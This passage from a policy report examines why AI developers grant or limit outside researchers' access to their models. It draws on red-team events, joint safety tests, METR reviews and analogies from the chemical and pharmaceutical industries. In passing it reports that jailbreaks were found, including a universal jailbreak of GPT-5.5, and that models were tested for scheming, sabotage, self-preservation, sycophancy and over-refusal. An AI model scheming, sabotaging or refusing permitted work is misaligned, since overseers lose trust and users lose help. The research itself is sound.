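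Suppose the first developer to open up loses sales worth 1. If it joined alone, it would net 0.3 − 1 = −0.7, even with the members-only benefit. If all five joined, the loss might disappear because customers could see everyone's flaws, and each developer would then net 3.5. Every developer would then want to join with the others, but none would want to go first. The last one outside would get 3.2 and might still be tempted to stay out, since it would do better than the members if looking flawless won it new customers worth more than 0.3.

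Information that a developer discloses can be used against it. California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack relies partly on incidents that OpenAI itself reported. But a developer with unusually good safeguards may gain by being the first to give researchers access, since they would confirm that its safeguards are good before its rivals had anything to show.

### The public test at DEF CON in 2023

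AI Village, a community of hackers and data scientists, met with reluctance when it tried to organize a public test of several companies' language models at DEF CON, an annual security conference in Las Vegas. According to AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, a few developers were interested before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, but none were afterward, when users were publicizing the harmful answers they had gotten from it. The companies' AI specialists understood the plan, but their lawyers and communications staff did not. By the end of January 2023, the organizers had decided to cancel.

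They revived the event with help from SeedAI, a nonprofit, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. On May 4 the White House announced it with six companies that would supply models: Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Stability AI. Cohere and Meta signed on later, although employees who worked on their models had wanted to join with the first six. CyberScoop's *Fifty minutes to hack ChatGPT* also reported that it took the White House's involvement to persuade the companies to take part.

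Over two and a half days in August, 2,244 people held 17,469 conversations with the models, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. Each person had 50 minutes to attempt as many of 21 challenges as possible, such as getting a model to invent a geographic landmark or make a mathematical error. The National Science Foundation supported the event, Scale AI built the testing platform, Google supplied laptops and NVIDIA gave three graphics processors as prizes. The companies mainly contributed access to their models.

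In return, the companies received tests they couldn't easily run themselves. Michael Sellitto, a policy official at Anthropic, told CyberScoop that a company can't do red-teaming "at scale" internally and needs people with different backgrounds. The organizers also planned to give the companies the data before anyone else, as Mislove (2023) explained on behalf of the White House in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*.

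The organizers hid which company had made each model because companies feared looking worse than their rivals. They also agreed to wait six months before disclosing flaws. Sven Cattell, who founded AI Village, told CyberScoop that the agreements were "more constraining than I'd like".

Because the results were anonymous, a company could not earn credit from them for a safer model. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the summary of the organizers' final report, which two of the participating companies, Cohere and Google, helped write. Customers couldn't use the results to choose between the companies' products, because the data did not label answers by company and because some companies had supplied research models with little safety training while others had supplied systems with additional safety layers.

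The results helped researchers understand language models in general. The most successful attacks often looked like ordinary use, such as asking for a story or claiming to be an expert. This suggests that innocent users could get false or harmful answers by accident. The organizers put the conversations online, so companies that hadn't taken part could learn from them too.

At the 2024 event, AI Village tested a single model, OLMo, which a nonprofit had released openly. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge* explains that participants looked for flaws missing from the model card, a document that describes what a model is supposed to do. Because the model was open, the organizers didn't have to negotiate with eight companies again, but the event produced no findings about those companies' products.

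### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, in 2023. That October they helped set up a fund of more than $10 million for independent research, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The other supporters were Schmidt Sciences, the Packard and McGovern foundations, and Jaan Tallinn, an investor who funds AI safety research.

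The Fund has made two rounds of grants. In December 2025, Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* named 11 recipients who had received more than $5 million in total, or more than $450,000 each on average. The Fund had chosen them from over 100 proposals. The recipients included Apollo Research, SecureBio and Faculty, which also work with individual developers, and universities such as Caltech and Toronto.

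These grants pay for methods that any developer could use. Apollo Research is building monitors that detect scheming by AI agents from their outputs, and FAR.AI is studying how safety and vulnerability to attack vary among language models. The free-riding example implies that developers will spend little on work like this, and $10 million is a small amount for four rich companies and several philanthropists. OpenAI alone committed the same amount in credits to cyber defense, though credits cost it less than cash.

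Amazon and Meta joined the Forum in May 2024, but the Fund's page still names only the four founding companies as corporate supporters. This looks like free riding, although the Forum may not have asked the new members to pay. Philanthropists can partly solve the problem by paying part of each developer's contribution. In the example, if a donor paid more than 1.2 of each contribution, the developer's cost would fall below 0.8, and contributing would be worthwhile even without a members-only benefit. But donors would then be paying for most of the scheme.

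The Fund also lost its independent administrator, the nonprofit Meridian Institute, which announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum now manages the money itself and plans to spend the rest on narrowly defined projects that address urgent problems in AI safety and security. This means the developers' own association oversees grants for research on their products. An administrator outside the industry would have more freedom to fund a project that the developers disliked.

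The Forum's shared methods similarly benefit outsiders. Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes a common way to rate jailbreaks, which are techniques that get around a model's safeguards. The ratings are based on the capabilities a jailbreak unlocks, their range, and how easily someone could discover and use it. Five member companies publicly endorsed the framework, and any other developer can use it free. Competitors can cooperate fairly easily on a rating method because none of them has to reveal a new flaw to write one.

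### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more direct exchange in the summer of 2025. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models, with some safeguards switched off, and both published their findings on August 27. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) explain in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* that Anthropic's tests covered flattery of users, self-preservation, help with misuse and the ability to undermine oversight.

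Both companies learned of weaknesses in their own models. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 readily helped with simulated requests to plan terrorist attacks and design biological weapons, but Anthropic found OpenAI's o3 better aligned than its own models. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the time in tests for made-up facts, and that certain jailbreaks worked better on them than on OpenAI's models. Anthropic acknowledged that its setup may have put OpenAI's models at a disadvantage, especially in tasks with external tools.

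The exchange avoided free riding because each company had to open its models to get the other's tests. The companies also published on the same day, so neither was alone in revealing flaws. The results were less damaging because they were slightly out of date. OpenAI (2025) pointed out that it had since launched GPT-5, with improvements in some of the areas tested.

A swap between two companies is harder to extend to a whole industry. If five developers each tested all the others' models, they would need 20 sets of tests. An intermediary could test all five models in the same way with five sets. It would also be a more credible judge than a competitor, which benefits if customers think badly of the model it tests. The swap also gave no access to either company's outside critics.

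The cooperation also depended on a commercial relationship that broke down shortly after the tests. iAfrica's *OpenAI and Anthropic Partner on Rare Joint Safety Tests* reports that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude, alleging that OpenAI had broken its terms by using Claude data for competitive purposes. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, still hoped that such tests would become regular, and both companies wanted other developers to do something similar.

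In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were negotiating a legally binding agreement for more tests. Each would get API access to the other's commercial models and promise not to keep the data, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026), which cites The Information. That promise would address the complaint Anthropic made in 2025, but it could prevent testers from rechecking a surprising result. The companies had not completed the agreement, and the reported terms covered only models already on the market.

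### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

None of these AI schemes has produced good evidence about whether members behave better than nonmembers. Such evidence exists for the US chemical industry, because factories must report their emissions of toxic chemicals to the government.

The chemical industry began a program called Responsible Care in 1989. An accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans with a favorable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 percent between 1980 and 1990. Polls suggested that most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so the Chemical Manufacturers Association required all its members to adopt ten principles and six codes with more than 100 management practices.

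The codes required companies to take certain actions but didn't set the results they had to achieve. A company had to work on reducing waste, for example, but it chose its own target and could comply by redesigning a factory or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The program didn't require anyone outside to check the report. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel persistent offenders, but it had never expelled a company for failing to meet the program's requirements.

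King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) compared members with nonmembers using data on 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. It weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and type of production. Larger and better-known companies were more likely to join, as Olson's argument predicts, but so were companies that polluted more than similar competitors. These heavier polluters may have joined to learn from cleaner companies, or to protect themselves from criticism and lawsuits.

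Members did not reduce their pollution faster than nonmembers. In some models they improved more slowly, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so King and Lenox warned against firmly concluding that membership had made companies worse. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start.

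The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in that period. Nonmembers improved faster after the program began than they had before, while members kept roughly the same pace. King and Lenox suggest that the program may have drawn critics' attention toward nonmembers. If so, the program protected its members without making them change.

King and Lenox contrast this with the nuclear power industry, which created its own safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The Institute had fewer members, they competed less with each other, and it could turn to a government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It twice gave the Commission its assessment of a plant, and in one case the Commission ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox concluded that a voluntary program may need penalties that "informed outsiders" can impose.

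The chemical association later strengthened Responsible Care. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative said the association had replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification. The 2000 study therefore provides little evidence of how well the stricter program worked. According to the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King has since argued that effective programs use pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and often have third parties check compliance.

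An AI scheme could attract weak performers for the same reasons. A developer with a poor safety record would gain a lot from joining if membership made it look as careful as its rivals, especially if the scheme only required an access program, which the developer could provide by giving researchers a few credits for a public model. It would also be harder to expose than a polluter, because AI developers don't have to publish anything comparable to emissions data. Outsiders would need good access to the models to tell whether a member was keeping its promises.

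### Ways to get developers to join and contribute

A minimum membership can stop developers from waiting for each other. If the scheme in the example starts only when all five have signed, a developer that refuses gets nothing, while one that signs nets 2. A lower minimum works less well. With a minimum of three, each member would net only 0.4, while the two developers outside would get 2.4 each.

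But the developers have to believe that the scheme won't start without them. If four have signed and the fifth refuses, the four can still net 1.2 each by going ahead, so the fifth may refuse in the hope of getting 3.2. A minimum of five also lets one reluctant developer stop everyone else. At DEF CON, the White House provided some of the benefits of a minimum without a formal rule by announcing six companies at once. Cohere and Meta joined later.

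Common publication rules mainly help with developers' fear of going first. Developers could agree to undergo the same tests and publish all the results on the same day under their own names. Customers could then compare models, which the anonymous results from DEF CON did not allow. The rules would also need to cover what happens when a company delays its tests, since otherwise a developer expecting bad results could pull out just before publication.

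Developers are still far from agreeing on such rules. In a report on outside assessments, the Frontier Model Forum says that its members often differ in what they want from assessors and how they work with them, and that the lack of technical standards makes results difficult to compare. Even shared tests may not make results comparable. Anka Reuel, a researcher at Stanford University, told NPR that results become less consistent as evaluators move from single models to whole systems and groups of AI agents. A small difference between two companies' scores might reflect the test conditions more than the models. If every company has to agree on the rules, the most cautious one can insist on the weakest disclosure.

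Expulsion is useful only if members would lose something by leaving. In the example, a member that secretly contributes nothing while the other four pay gets 3.2 plus the members-only benefit of 1.5, for a total of 4.7. An honest member gets 3.5. If the scheme catches and expels cheats before they receive the members-only benefit, a cheat does worse on average than an honest member when the chance of getting caught is above 80 percent. A larger members-only benefit can make up for weaker checks. If it were 3, the chance of getting caught would only need to be above 40 percent.

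A scheme with five members may be reluctant to expel one, since it would lose a fifth of its funding and any influence over a company that needed attention. It could start with smaller penalties, such as publishing the name of a member that missed a deadline or suspending that member's access to the shared list of researchers. An independent intermediary would be better able to impose these penalties than a board of competitors, provided the developers couldn't easily cut its budget in response.

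Customers and insurers outside the scheme can create a benefit that only members receive. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments include audit requirements when they buy AI, with particularly strong requirements for uses such as health and defense. If a government bought only from developers in the access scheme, and each of the five developers could make a profit of more than 1.2 from its contracts, all five would have a reason to join. An insurer could do the same by offering members a discount on premiums, but only if it was willing to cover AI risks.

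Buyers can also free ride on each other. A hospital that insists on outside testing may have to accept a more expensive or less capable model, while other hospitals benefit from the testing it required. Governments and very large companies are more likely to insist on testing because they buy enough to change a developer's behavior on their own.

### Antitrust limits on joint terms

Developers compete with each other, so antitrust law limits the terms they can agree on to make a scheme work. The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrict competition. King and Lenox say the chemical association had so little control over its members partly because antitrust rules often limit the penalties that competitors can impose on each other.

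Members-only benefits create the most obvious difficulty. The more valuable they are, the more developers will want to join, but the more a company suffers if the members keep it out. In 1945 the US Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press, a news agency owned by newspapers, because its rules let members block their local competitors from joining. An AI scheme would be legally safer if any developer that met published, objective conditions could join, including a startup that couldn't afford the full contribution.

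Antitrust law can prohibit an agreement among competitors even if its purpose is safety. An association of engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. AI developers would be in a fairly strong legal position if they shared the cost of vetting or used the same application form. They would take a larger risk if they agreed on a maximum payment for evaluators or promised each other not to offer better publication rights. A joint promise to delay new models until researchers had tested them would also need careful legal advice, since it would affect when customers could buy competing products.

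The US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission used to publish guidelines on how competitors could work together, including "safety zones" for collaborations they were unlikely to challenge. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024, according to AI Central's newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel*. In February 2026 they asked for views on a replacement, but they hadn't issued one when the article appeared. Anthropic has said that clearer antitrust rules would help determine whether and how AI labs can cooperate on safety standards.

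New guidelines might not help a scheme that included every leading developer. The International Center for Law and Economics, a research group, proposed protecting research collaborations whose members together have up to 25 percent of the market. Five leading developers would almost certainly have more. They would not be protected automatically, but they could still argue that the scheme's benefits outweighed any harm to competition.

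An intermediary can reduce the legal risk by writing its own terms, signing a separate contract with each developer and keeping their confidential information apart. The risk remains if the developers settle the terms among themselves and have the intermediary present them as its own, because a court could still treat that as an agreement between competitors.

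## What developers have chosen since 2023 and what it reveals

Developers' past choices offer some evidence of which incentives matter to them. The table covers OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI (which signed the White House Accord as SpaceXAI). It leaves out credits companies award through their own programs. Much of the detail on model tests in 2026 comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies partly on their answers to a survey.

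| Date | Developer and arrangement | Who chose the outsiders | Access | Duration | Who controlled publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | OpenAI: tests of GPT-4 | OpenAI | Early versions | Unclear | Unclear |
| July 2023 | Meta: Llama 2 weights | Open to anyone who accepted the license | White-box | Indefinite | Researchers |
| January 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic: model access through a US research program | The program | Black-box | Unclear | Researchers |
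| February–March 2024 | Google and xAI: Gemma and Grok-1 weights | Open to anyone | White-box | Indefinite | Researchers |
| June 2024 | Anthropic: UK government test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic chose the institute | Pre-release model | Unclear | Unclear; the US institute received the results |
| August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic: agreements with the US AI Safety Institute | Each company agreed terms with the institute | Models before and after release | Unclear | Unclear |
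| August 2025 | OpenAI: gpt-oss weights | Open to anyone | White-box | Indefinite | Researchers |
| November 2025 | xAI: Grok 4.1 | No outside testers named | – | – | – |
| Early 2026 | Google: tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | Black-box, some filters off | 2–3 weeks | Google, in its own summary |
| February–March 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI: METR's joint assessment | Each company agreed to METR | Internal models and their reasoning text | Unclear | METR, except for confidential facts |
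| March 2026 | Anthropic: METR's review of a risk report | Anthropic | Unredacted report | Unclear | METR |
| April 2026 | Anthropic: UK government test of Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic chose the institute | Black-box, with reasoning text | Unclear | The institute, after Anthropic's review |
| April 2026 | Meta: tests of Muse Spark | Meta | Black-box, no refusal training | Unclear | Unclear |
| April 2026 | OpenAI: tests of GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | Black-box, no refusal training, some reasoning text | 2–3 weeks | OpenAI, for pre-release results |
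| October–November 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI: embedded assessors | The company | Some internal systems | Six weeks to four months at OpenAI, where known | The assessors, subject to redaction |

Four of the incentives predict different patterns in these choices:

- If vetting costs mattered most, developers would often let someone else choose the researchers.
- If credibility mattered most, they would rely on a few evaluators the public already trusts.
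- If control mattered most, access would be short, easy to withdraw and subject to review before publication.
- If law mattered most, access would expand when legal duties took effect.

### Developers rarely let others choose

The clearest case of developers letting an intermediary choose the researchers is the National AI Research Resource pilot. When the US government launched it in January 2024, OpenAI pledged up to $1 million in credits for work on subjects such as AI safety, and Anthropic offered access to ten researchers working on climate change. Researchers applied to the program rather than to the companies. OpenAI's pledge was worth as much as 1,000 of its own $1,000 research grants, but the credits were for models that any customer could use.

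Releasing a model's weights requires even less vetting work, because nobody has to approve individual researchers. Every company in the table except Anthropic has done this. But the company also gives up all control over the released model, and Google and OpenAI have released weights only for their less capable models. OpenAI released gpt-oss two days before GPT-5, which it kept closed. Researchers can study how gpt-oss works internally, but they can't be sure their findings apply to GPT-5.

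In the other arrangements, the developer chose the outside organization or agreed to work with it. Developers don't save much by delegating the choice of six or eight evaluators, so those cases provide little evidence about vetting costs. Developers' credit programs are a better test because they attract far more applicants, and developers run those themselves too.

Developers have found ways to handle applications with less work. Anthropic, for example, doesn't answer unsuccessful applicants. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, part of an annual index of AI companies' openness, gave OpenAI no credit for its research grants in 2025 because the company had not disclosed its selection criteria or how soon applicants would hear back. Delegating vetting would not save much work for a company that already does little of it.

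### The same few evaluators

Developers rely on a small group of evaluators. In their answers to the 2026 survey, OpenAI, Google and Meta all named Apollo Research as a tester. OpenAI and Meta also named Irregular and SecureBio, and OpenAI and Anthropic named the UK AI Security Institute. This fits the prediction about credibility, since a favorable result is more convincing from an organization whose work people know.

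Government institutes also have the advantage of not depending on the developer for money. OpenAI listed the UK institute, its US counterpart and METR as having no financial ties to the company, but did not list Apollo, Irregular or SecureBio. OpenAI says it offers to pay all its outside assessors, some of whom decline, and that payment never depends on the results.

Credibility doesn't explain every choice. Meta named eight organizations that worked on Muse Spark, more than Anthropic or Google named for their models. One was Scale AI, which tested whether the model resisted harmful requests. Meta had bought 49 percent of Scale in June 2025, and Scale's founder had left to run Meta's AI lab. Scale may have done the work well, but a skeptical customer would have preferred a tester that Meta didn't partly own.

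Developers have also rarely had someone independent check their own tests, though this is a fairly cheap way to make the tests more credible. The Future of Life Institute looked for such checks on tests for dangerous capabilities and found none mentioned for the flagship model of any of the nine companies.

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to help with biological or cyber attacks. Few outside groups had the equipment to run that experiment, so OpenAI ran it itself and showed outside experts its methods and results over several weeks, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). The experts recommended changes, and OpenAI published which ones it adopted and why it rejected the others.

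Anthropic has gone further with METR. In early 2026 it gave METR an unredacted report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage, such as secretly undermining the work people gave it. METR (2026) published its review, with an appendix on how it did the work. METR later criticized the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic still let METR review the same section of its next report, and METR published that review in November. Anthropic probably would not have invited METR back if it cared only about avoiding criticism.

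### Short access and prior approval

The terms of most tests fit the prediction about control. The survey asked companies for the deepest access they had given any outside tester before release, on a scale of five levels:

1. the ordinary model with its usual filters;
2. the model with its filters off;
3. a version without refusal training or filters;
4. fine-tuning without safety checks;
5. direct access to the model's weights or activations.

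Google chose the second level and OpenAI and Meta chose the third, so all three stayed within AL1, the shallowest access level. Anthropic didn't answer. OpenAI and Google gave their testers at most 15 business days, though even AL1 calls for at least 20. OpenAI, Google and Meta also limited how many queries testers could send, but allowed them more than ordinary customers.

OpenAI's contracts also give it control over publication. Under excerpts the company published in November 2025, an evaluator must get written approval before publishing its work. Results from a model that is still unreleased at the time of publication count as confidential, and so do results from unreleased versions of a model. An evaluator that found a serious flaw in an early version might therefore still need permission to describe it after the finished model came out. Another excerpt ends the confidentiality duty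 after two years, except for trade secrets.

OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. The risk of leaks is a good reason to check for confidential material, but it doesn't explain why the company needs to approve the facts. OpenAI could point out mistakes in a draft and publish a reply if the evaluator disagreed. The contract may give OpenAI more power than it normally uses, though. METR said that OpenAI's review had not led it to change the conclusions or tone of its GPT-5 report.

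Developers also control when tests end. The UK institute took six hours to find a universal jailbreak (a technique that works on many different requests) for GPT-5.5. OpenAI changed its safeguards, but the institute could not verify the final version before release, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). OpenAI said other outside testers had confirmed the fix worked. That may be true, but the institute was especially well placed to check because it had found the problem, and OpenAI had no obligation to wait for it.

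The outside tests of GPT-5.5 also finished after OpenAI had made the model widely available to its own staff. The findings could still affect the public release, but they came too late to inform the decision to use the model internally. Meta said outside tests of Muse Spark finished before it made the model widely available to its staff.

METR's joint assessment is the best evidence against the prediction about control. METR thanked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for more direct access to non-public information and more editorial independence than it had received in earlier evaluations. It tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026, so each company would have another chance to refuse. Companies can also refuse government testers. Anthropic let the UK institute test Opus 4.7 but later declined to let it test Mythos 5.1.

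### Legal deadlines had little visible effect

Outside testing began well before any law required it. OpenAI gave outsiders early versions of GPT-4 in 2023, and OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute on the same day in August 2024. The EU AI Act's duties for the most capable models didn't begin until August 2025.

Meta brought in outsiders to test Muse Spark even though it had refused to sign the EU Code of Practice. xAI signed the Code's safety chapter, which commits companies to independent testing, but its documentation for Grok 4.1 doesn't specify any. xAI may have arranged tests without mentioning them, or it may have relied on one of the Code's exceptions.

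Law may have had more effect on what companies disclose. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to summarize how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. The law doesn't require developers to use outside evaluators, so they can comply by reporting that none took part. But a company may not want to publish that, and Meta could have considered this when it chose testers for Muse Spark.

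*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points to a similarly weak effect. Companies that had signed the EU Code scored slightly higher than those that hadn't. Most of the difference came from information about matters such as usage policies, and companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign.

Stronger legal duties could change this pattern. Illinois' SB 315 requires annual outside audits of how well large developers follow their safety frameworks, starting in January 2028. If developers mainly respond to law, some should start hiring auditors in 2027.

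### Choices that followed political pressure or an incident

Political pressure explains the timing of several arrangements better than law does. In July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were among seven companies that made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. That October, President Biden issued an executive order on AI, and the US AI Safety Institute followed. In August 2024, agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institute access to their new models before and after release, according to the security news site SC Media.

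These agreements outlasted the policy behind them. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but it still tested GPT-5.5 in 2026. Once a developer has agreed on procedures with a government tester, continuing may be easier than having to explain why it stopped.

The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 had the most obvious effect. METR and Redwood's inquiry into the attack, the September pledges and OpenAI's November agreements all came after it. METR and Redwood's review of OpenAI's monitoring also looks like a response, but it may have started for another reason. It began on July 21, the day OpenAI publicly disclosed its role in the attack. OpenAI had learned of that role only a day earlier and would have had trouble arranging that kind of access overnight.

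Other deep access came before the attack. METR's joint assessment took place in February and March, and 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) mentions a red-teamer who spent three weeks inside Anthropic earlier in the year. The attack therefore probably sped up OpenAI's move toward embedded assessment, which its main rival had already tried on a small scale.

Developers have also faced public pressure after delays in publishing safety documents. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that Google was late to release a model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, and that British lawmakers questioned whether the company had kept its public commitments.

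### How the five companies differ

The prediction about control best explains the terms of access, and credibility explains much about who receives it. The companies combine the two differently.

OpenAI works with the most varied group of outside testers and has published the most about its terms, including some unflattering ones. Anthropic named only the UK institute as a tester of Opus 4.7, but it has shown METR unredacted reports and accepted public criticism. Google pays private firms to test its models and has the final say over the summary in its model documents. Google says it doesn't keep its testers' prompts and answers.

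Meta combines very open and very closed practices. Anyone can study the weights of Llama 4, but Meta published no technical report on how it made the model. Meta's score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell by 29 points in a year, to about half its previous level. Meta did not release the weights of Muse Spark when it launched the model, so outside researchers became as dependent on Meta's permission as they are on OpenAI's.

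xAI has released the weights of older Grok models but has shown little interest in inviting outside testers. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, it answered that it had commissioned no independent tests for dangerous capabilities before release. It didn't respond to the 2026 survey at all, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). It also tied for the lowest score in the transparency index, with 14 points out of 100.

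The average score in that index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though the researchers had changed many of the questions, and harder questions may explain part of the drop. Anthropic lost 5 points, Google 6 and OpenAI 14. Wan and colleagues found that the five Frontier Model Forum members they scored, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all ranked in the middle. They suggest that these companies want to avoid a very low ranking but gain little from a high one. The same reasoning could explain why most of them invite some outside testers but give those testers only a few weeks.

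The scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into answering. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), OpenAI, Google and Meta submitted their own reports, while the researchers had to compile those for Anthropic and xAI. Anthropic might have scored higher if it had written its own.

### Secret contracts, hidden refusals and busy evaluators

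These conclusions about motives are tentative because most of the contracts are secret. OpenAI's published excerpts list the terms of the agreement as confidential information, so an evaluator may not be free to say what it agreed to. Survey answers supply only some of the missing details. Anthropic didn't say how long its testers had, and Meta didn't give the length of its tests or the publication terms. Other companies' contracts might be stricter than OpenAI's or much more generous.

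Refusals are even harder to see. Anthropic's decision about Mythos 5.1 became public, but evaluators have good reason to keep quiet about being turned away if they hope to be invited next time. The table may therefore make developers look more willing to grant access than they are. It would also leave out generous offers of access that an evaluator had no time to accept.

METR chose not to test GPT-5.5 directly, even though OpenAI had given it early access. It cited limited capacity and a broader pilot it was already running with OpenAI. When so few organizations can do this work, the same ones will keep appearing whether or not developers choose them for their reputation.

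Short tests are also weak evidence that a developer wants control, because it may just be in a hurry to release its model. Suppose 90 percent of developers that want control would give testers three weeks or less, as would 80 percent of those that are only in a hurry. If the two groups are equally common, a three-week test raises the chance that a developer wants control from 50 percent to just 53 percent. A right to approve results is stronger evidence, since being in a hurry is no reason to ask for one. If 90 percent of developers that want control would demand this right, but only 30 percent of those in a hurry would, finding it in a contract raises the chance from 50 percent to 75 percent.

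## Why drug companies joined data-sharing platforms before the law required it

AI developers keep most of their access contracts secret, which makes their motives hard to judge. Drug and medical device companies documented a similar choice much better. From 2011 onward, they had to decide whether to let outsiders analyze patient-level data, the anonymized record of each person in a clinical trial. Journals usually publish only summaries, so researchers need this data to check whether a drug works as well as its maker claims.

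A 2007 US law required companies to register their trials and post results for many of them, as Miller, Ross and colleagues explain in *Sharing of clinical trial data and results reporting practices* (2019). It did not require them to share patient-level data, and neither US nor EU law generally does today. Even so, 13 companies had listed about 3,000 trials on one shared website by the end of 2015.

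### From one bone graft to a shared website

Medtronic, a medical device company, acted first. It sold Infuse, a protein that surgeons use to make bones in the spine grow together. In June 2011 *The Spine Journal* published reports that researchers with financial ties to Medtronic had failed to report the risk of complications. The US Senate was also investigating, according to BioCentury's *Medtronic hires Yale to review InFuse following safety questions* (2011). On August 3, Medtronic gave Yale University about $2.5 million to commission two independent reviews and then open the data to other researchers. Medtronic (2011) promised to take no part in the choice of reviewers, the reviews or Yale's release of the data. Yale's side of this arrangement became the Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project.

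Yale hoped to finish the reviews in six months, but they took almost two years. Teams in Oregon and at the University of York analyzed 17 trials with more than 2,000 patients, and both found that Infuse worked about as well as bone taken from the patient's hip. Although Medtronic had handed over its data and the choice of reviewers, it could still present the findings as further evidence that the product was safe and effective (*First-of-Its-Kind Independent Review of INFUSE® Bone Graft Coordinated by Yale University*, 2013). The editor of the journal that published the reviews thought they should dampen enthusiasm for Infuse, according to Medical Xpress (2013).

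The British drug company GSK came next. In July 2012 the US Justice Department announced that GSK would plead guilty and pay $3 billion, partly for failing to report safety data about its diabetes drug Avandia. That October GSK's chief executive, Andrew Witty, promised to open its patient-level data. In January 2013 a group of researchers, journals and charities started AllTrials, a campaign for companies and universities to register every trial and report its results. GSK signed up the following month. On May 7, 2013, it opened its site for requesting data, with about 200 trials.

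Other companies were fighting disclosure at the time. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates drugs for the EU, had begun releasing trial documents on request. AbbVie and InterMune sued the agency in early 2013 to protect documents about their drugs, and in April a court temporarily blocked their release. In June the EMA published a draft policy to publish trial data without waiting for requests. The next month the main American and European trade associations, PhRMA and EFPIA, announced joint principles that committed their members to share patient-level data with qualified researchers starting in January 2014. AbbVie dropped its lawsuit in April 2014 after agreeing with the EMA on what to redact, and the agency adopted its final policy that October, according to *Meta-analysis of randomized clinical trials in the era of individual patient data*.

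In January 2014, two companies also adopted different models for sharing. GSK relaunched its site as Clinical Study Data Request (CSDR), which other companies could use. On January 30, Johnson & Johnson (2014) announced that YODA would make the final decision on every request for the company's drug trial data. Johnson & Johnson described this as the first time any company had given a completely independent body that power.

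Academics and companies then worried that researchers would have to deal with too many separate systems. *A Global, Neutral Platform for Sharing Trial Data* (Bierer, Li and colleagues, 2016) proposed a common platform, which opened in July 2018 as Vivli, an independent nonprofit.

### From proposal to analysis

GSK's original procedure, which Nisen and Rockhold (2013) describe in *Access to Patient-Level Data from GlaxoSmithKline Clinical Trials*, worked as follows:

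1. A researcher chose trials from a public list or asked about one that wasn't on it.
2. They submitted a proposal with an analysis plan, a publication plan, the team's qualifications and any conflicts of interest. The team was supposed to include a statistician.
3. An outside panel judged the scientific rationale, the relevance to patients and the team's qualifications, usually within 30 days.
4. The researcher signed an agreement to use the data only for the approved purpose and not to try to identify patients.
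5. GSK removed identifying details and destroyed the key that linked the new records to the originals.
6. The researcher analyzed the data on a password-protected website for up to 12 months. They could download their results but not the data.
7. They posted a summary of the results and sought to publish them. GSK received a copy of the manuscript only after the researcher had sent it to a journal, and it had no say over the content.

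GSK received a free license to use any invention that came out of the research. Researchers also had to report safety concerns to the company and to regulators immediately.

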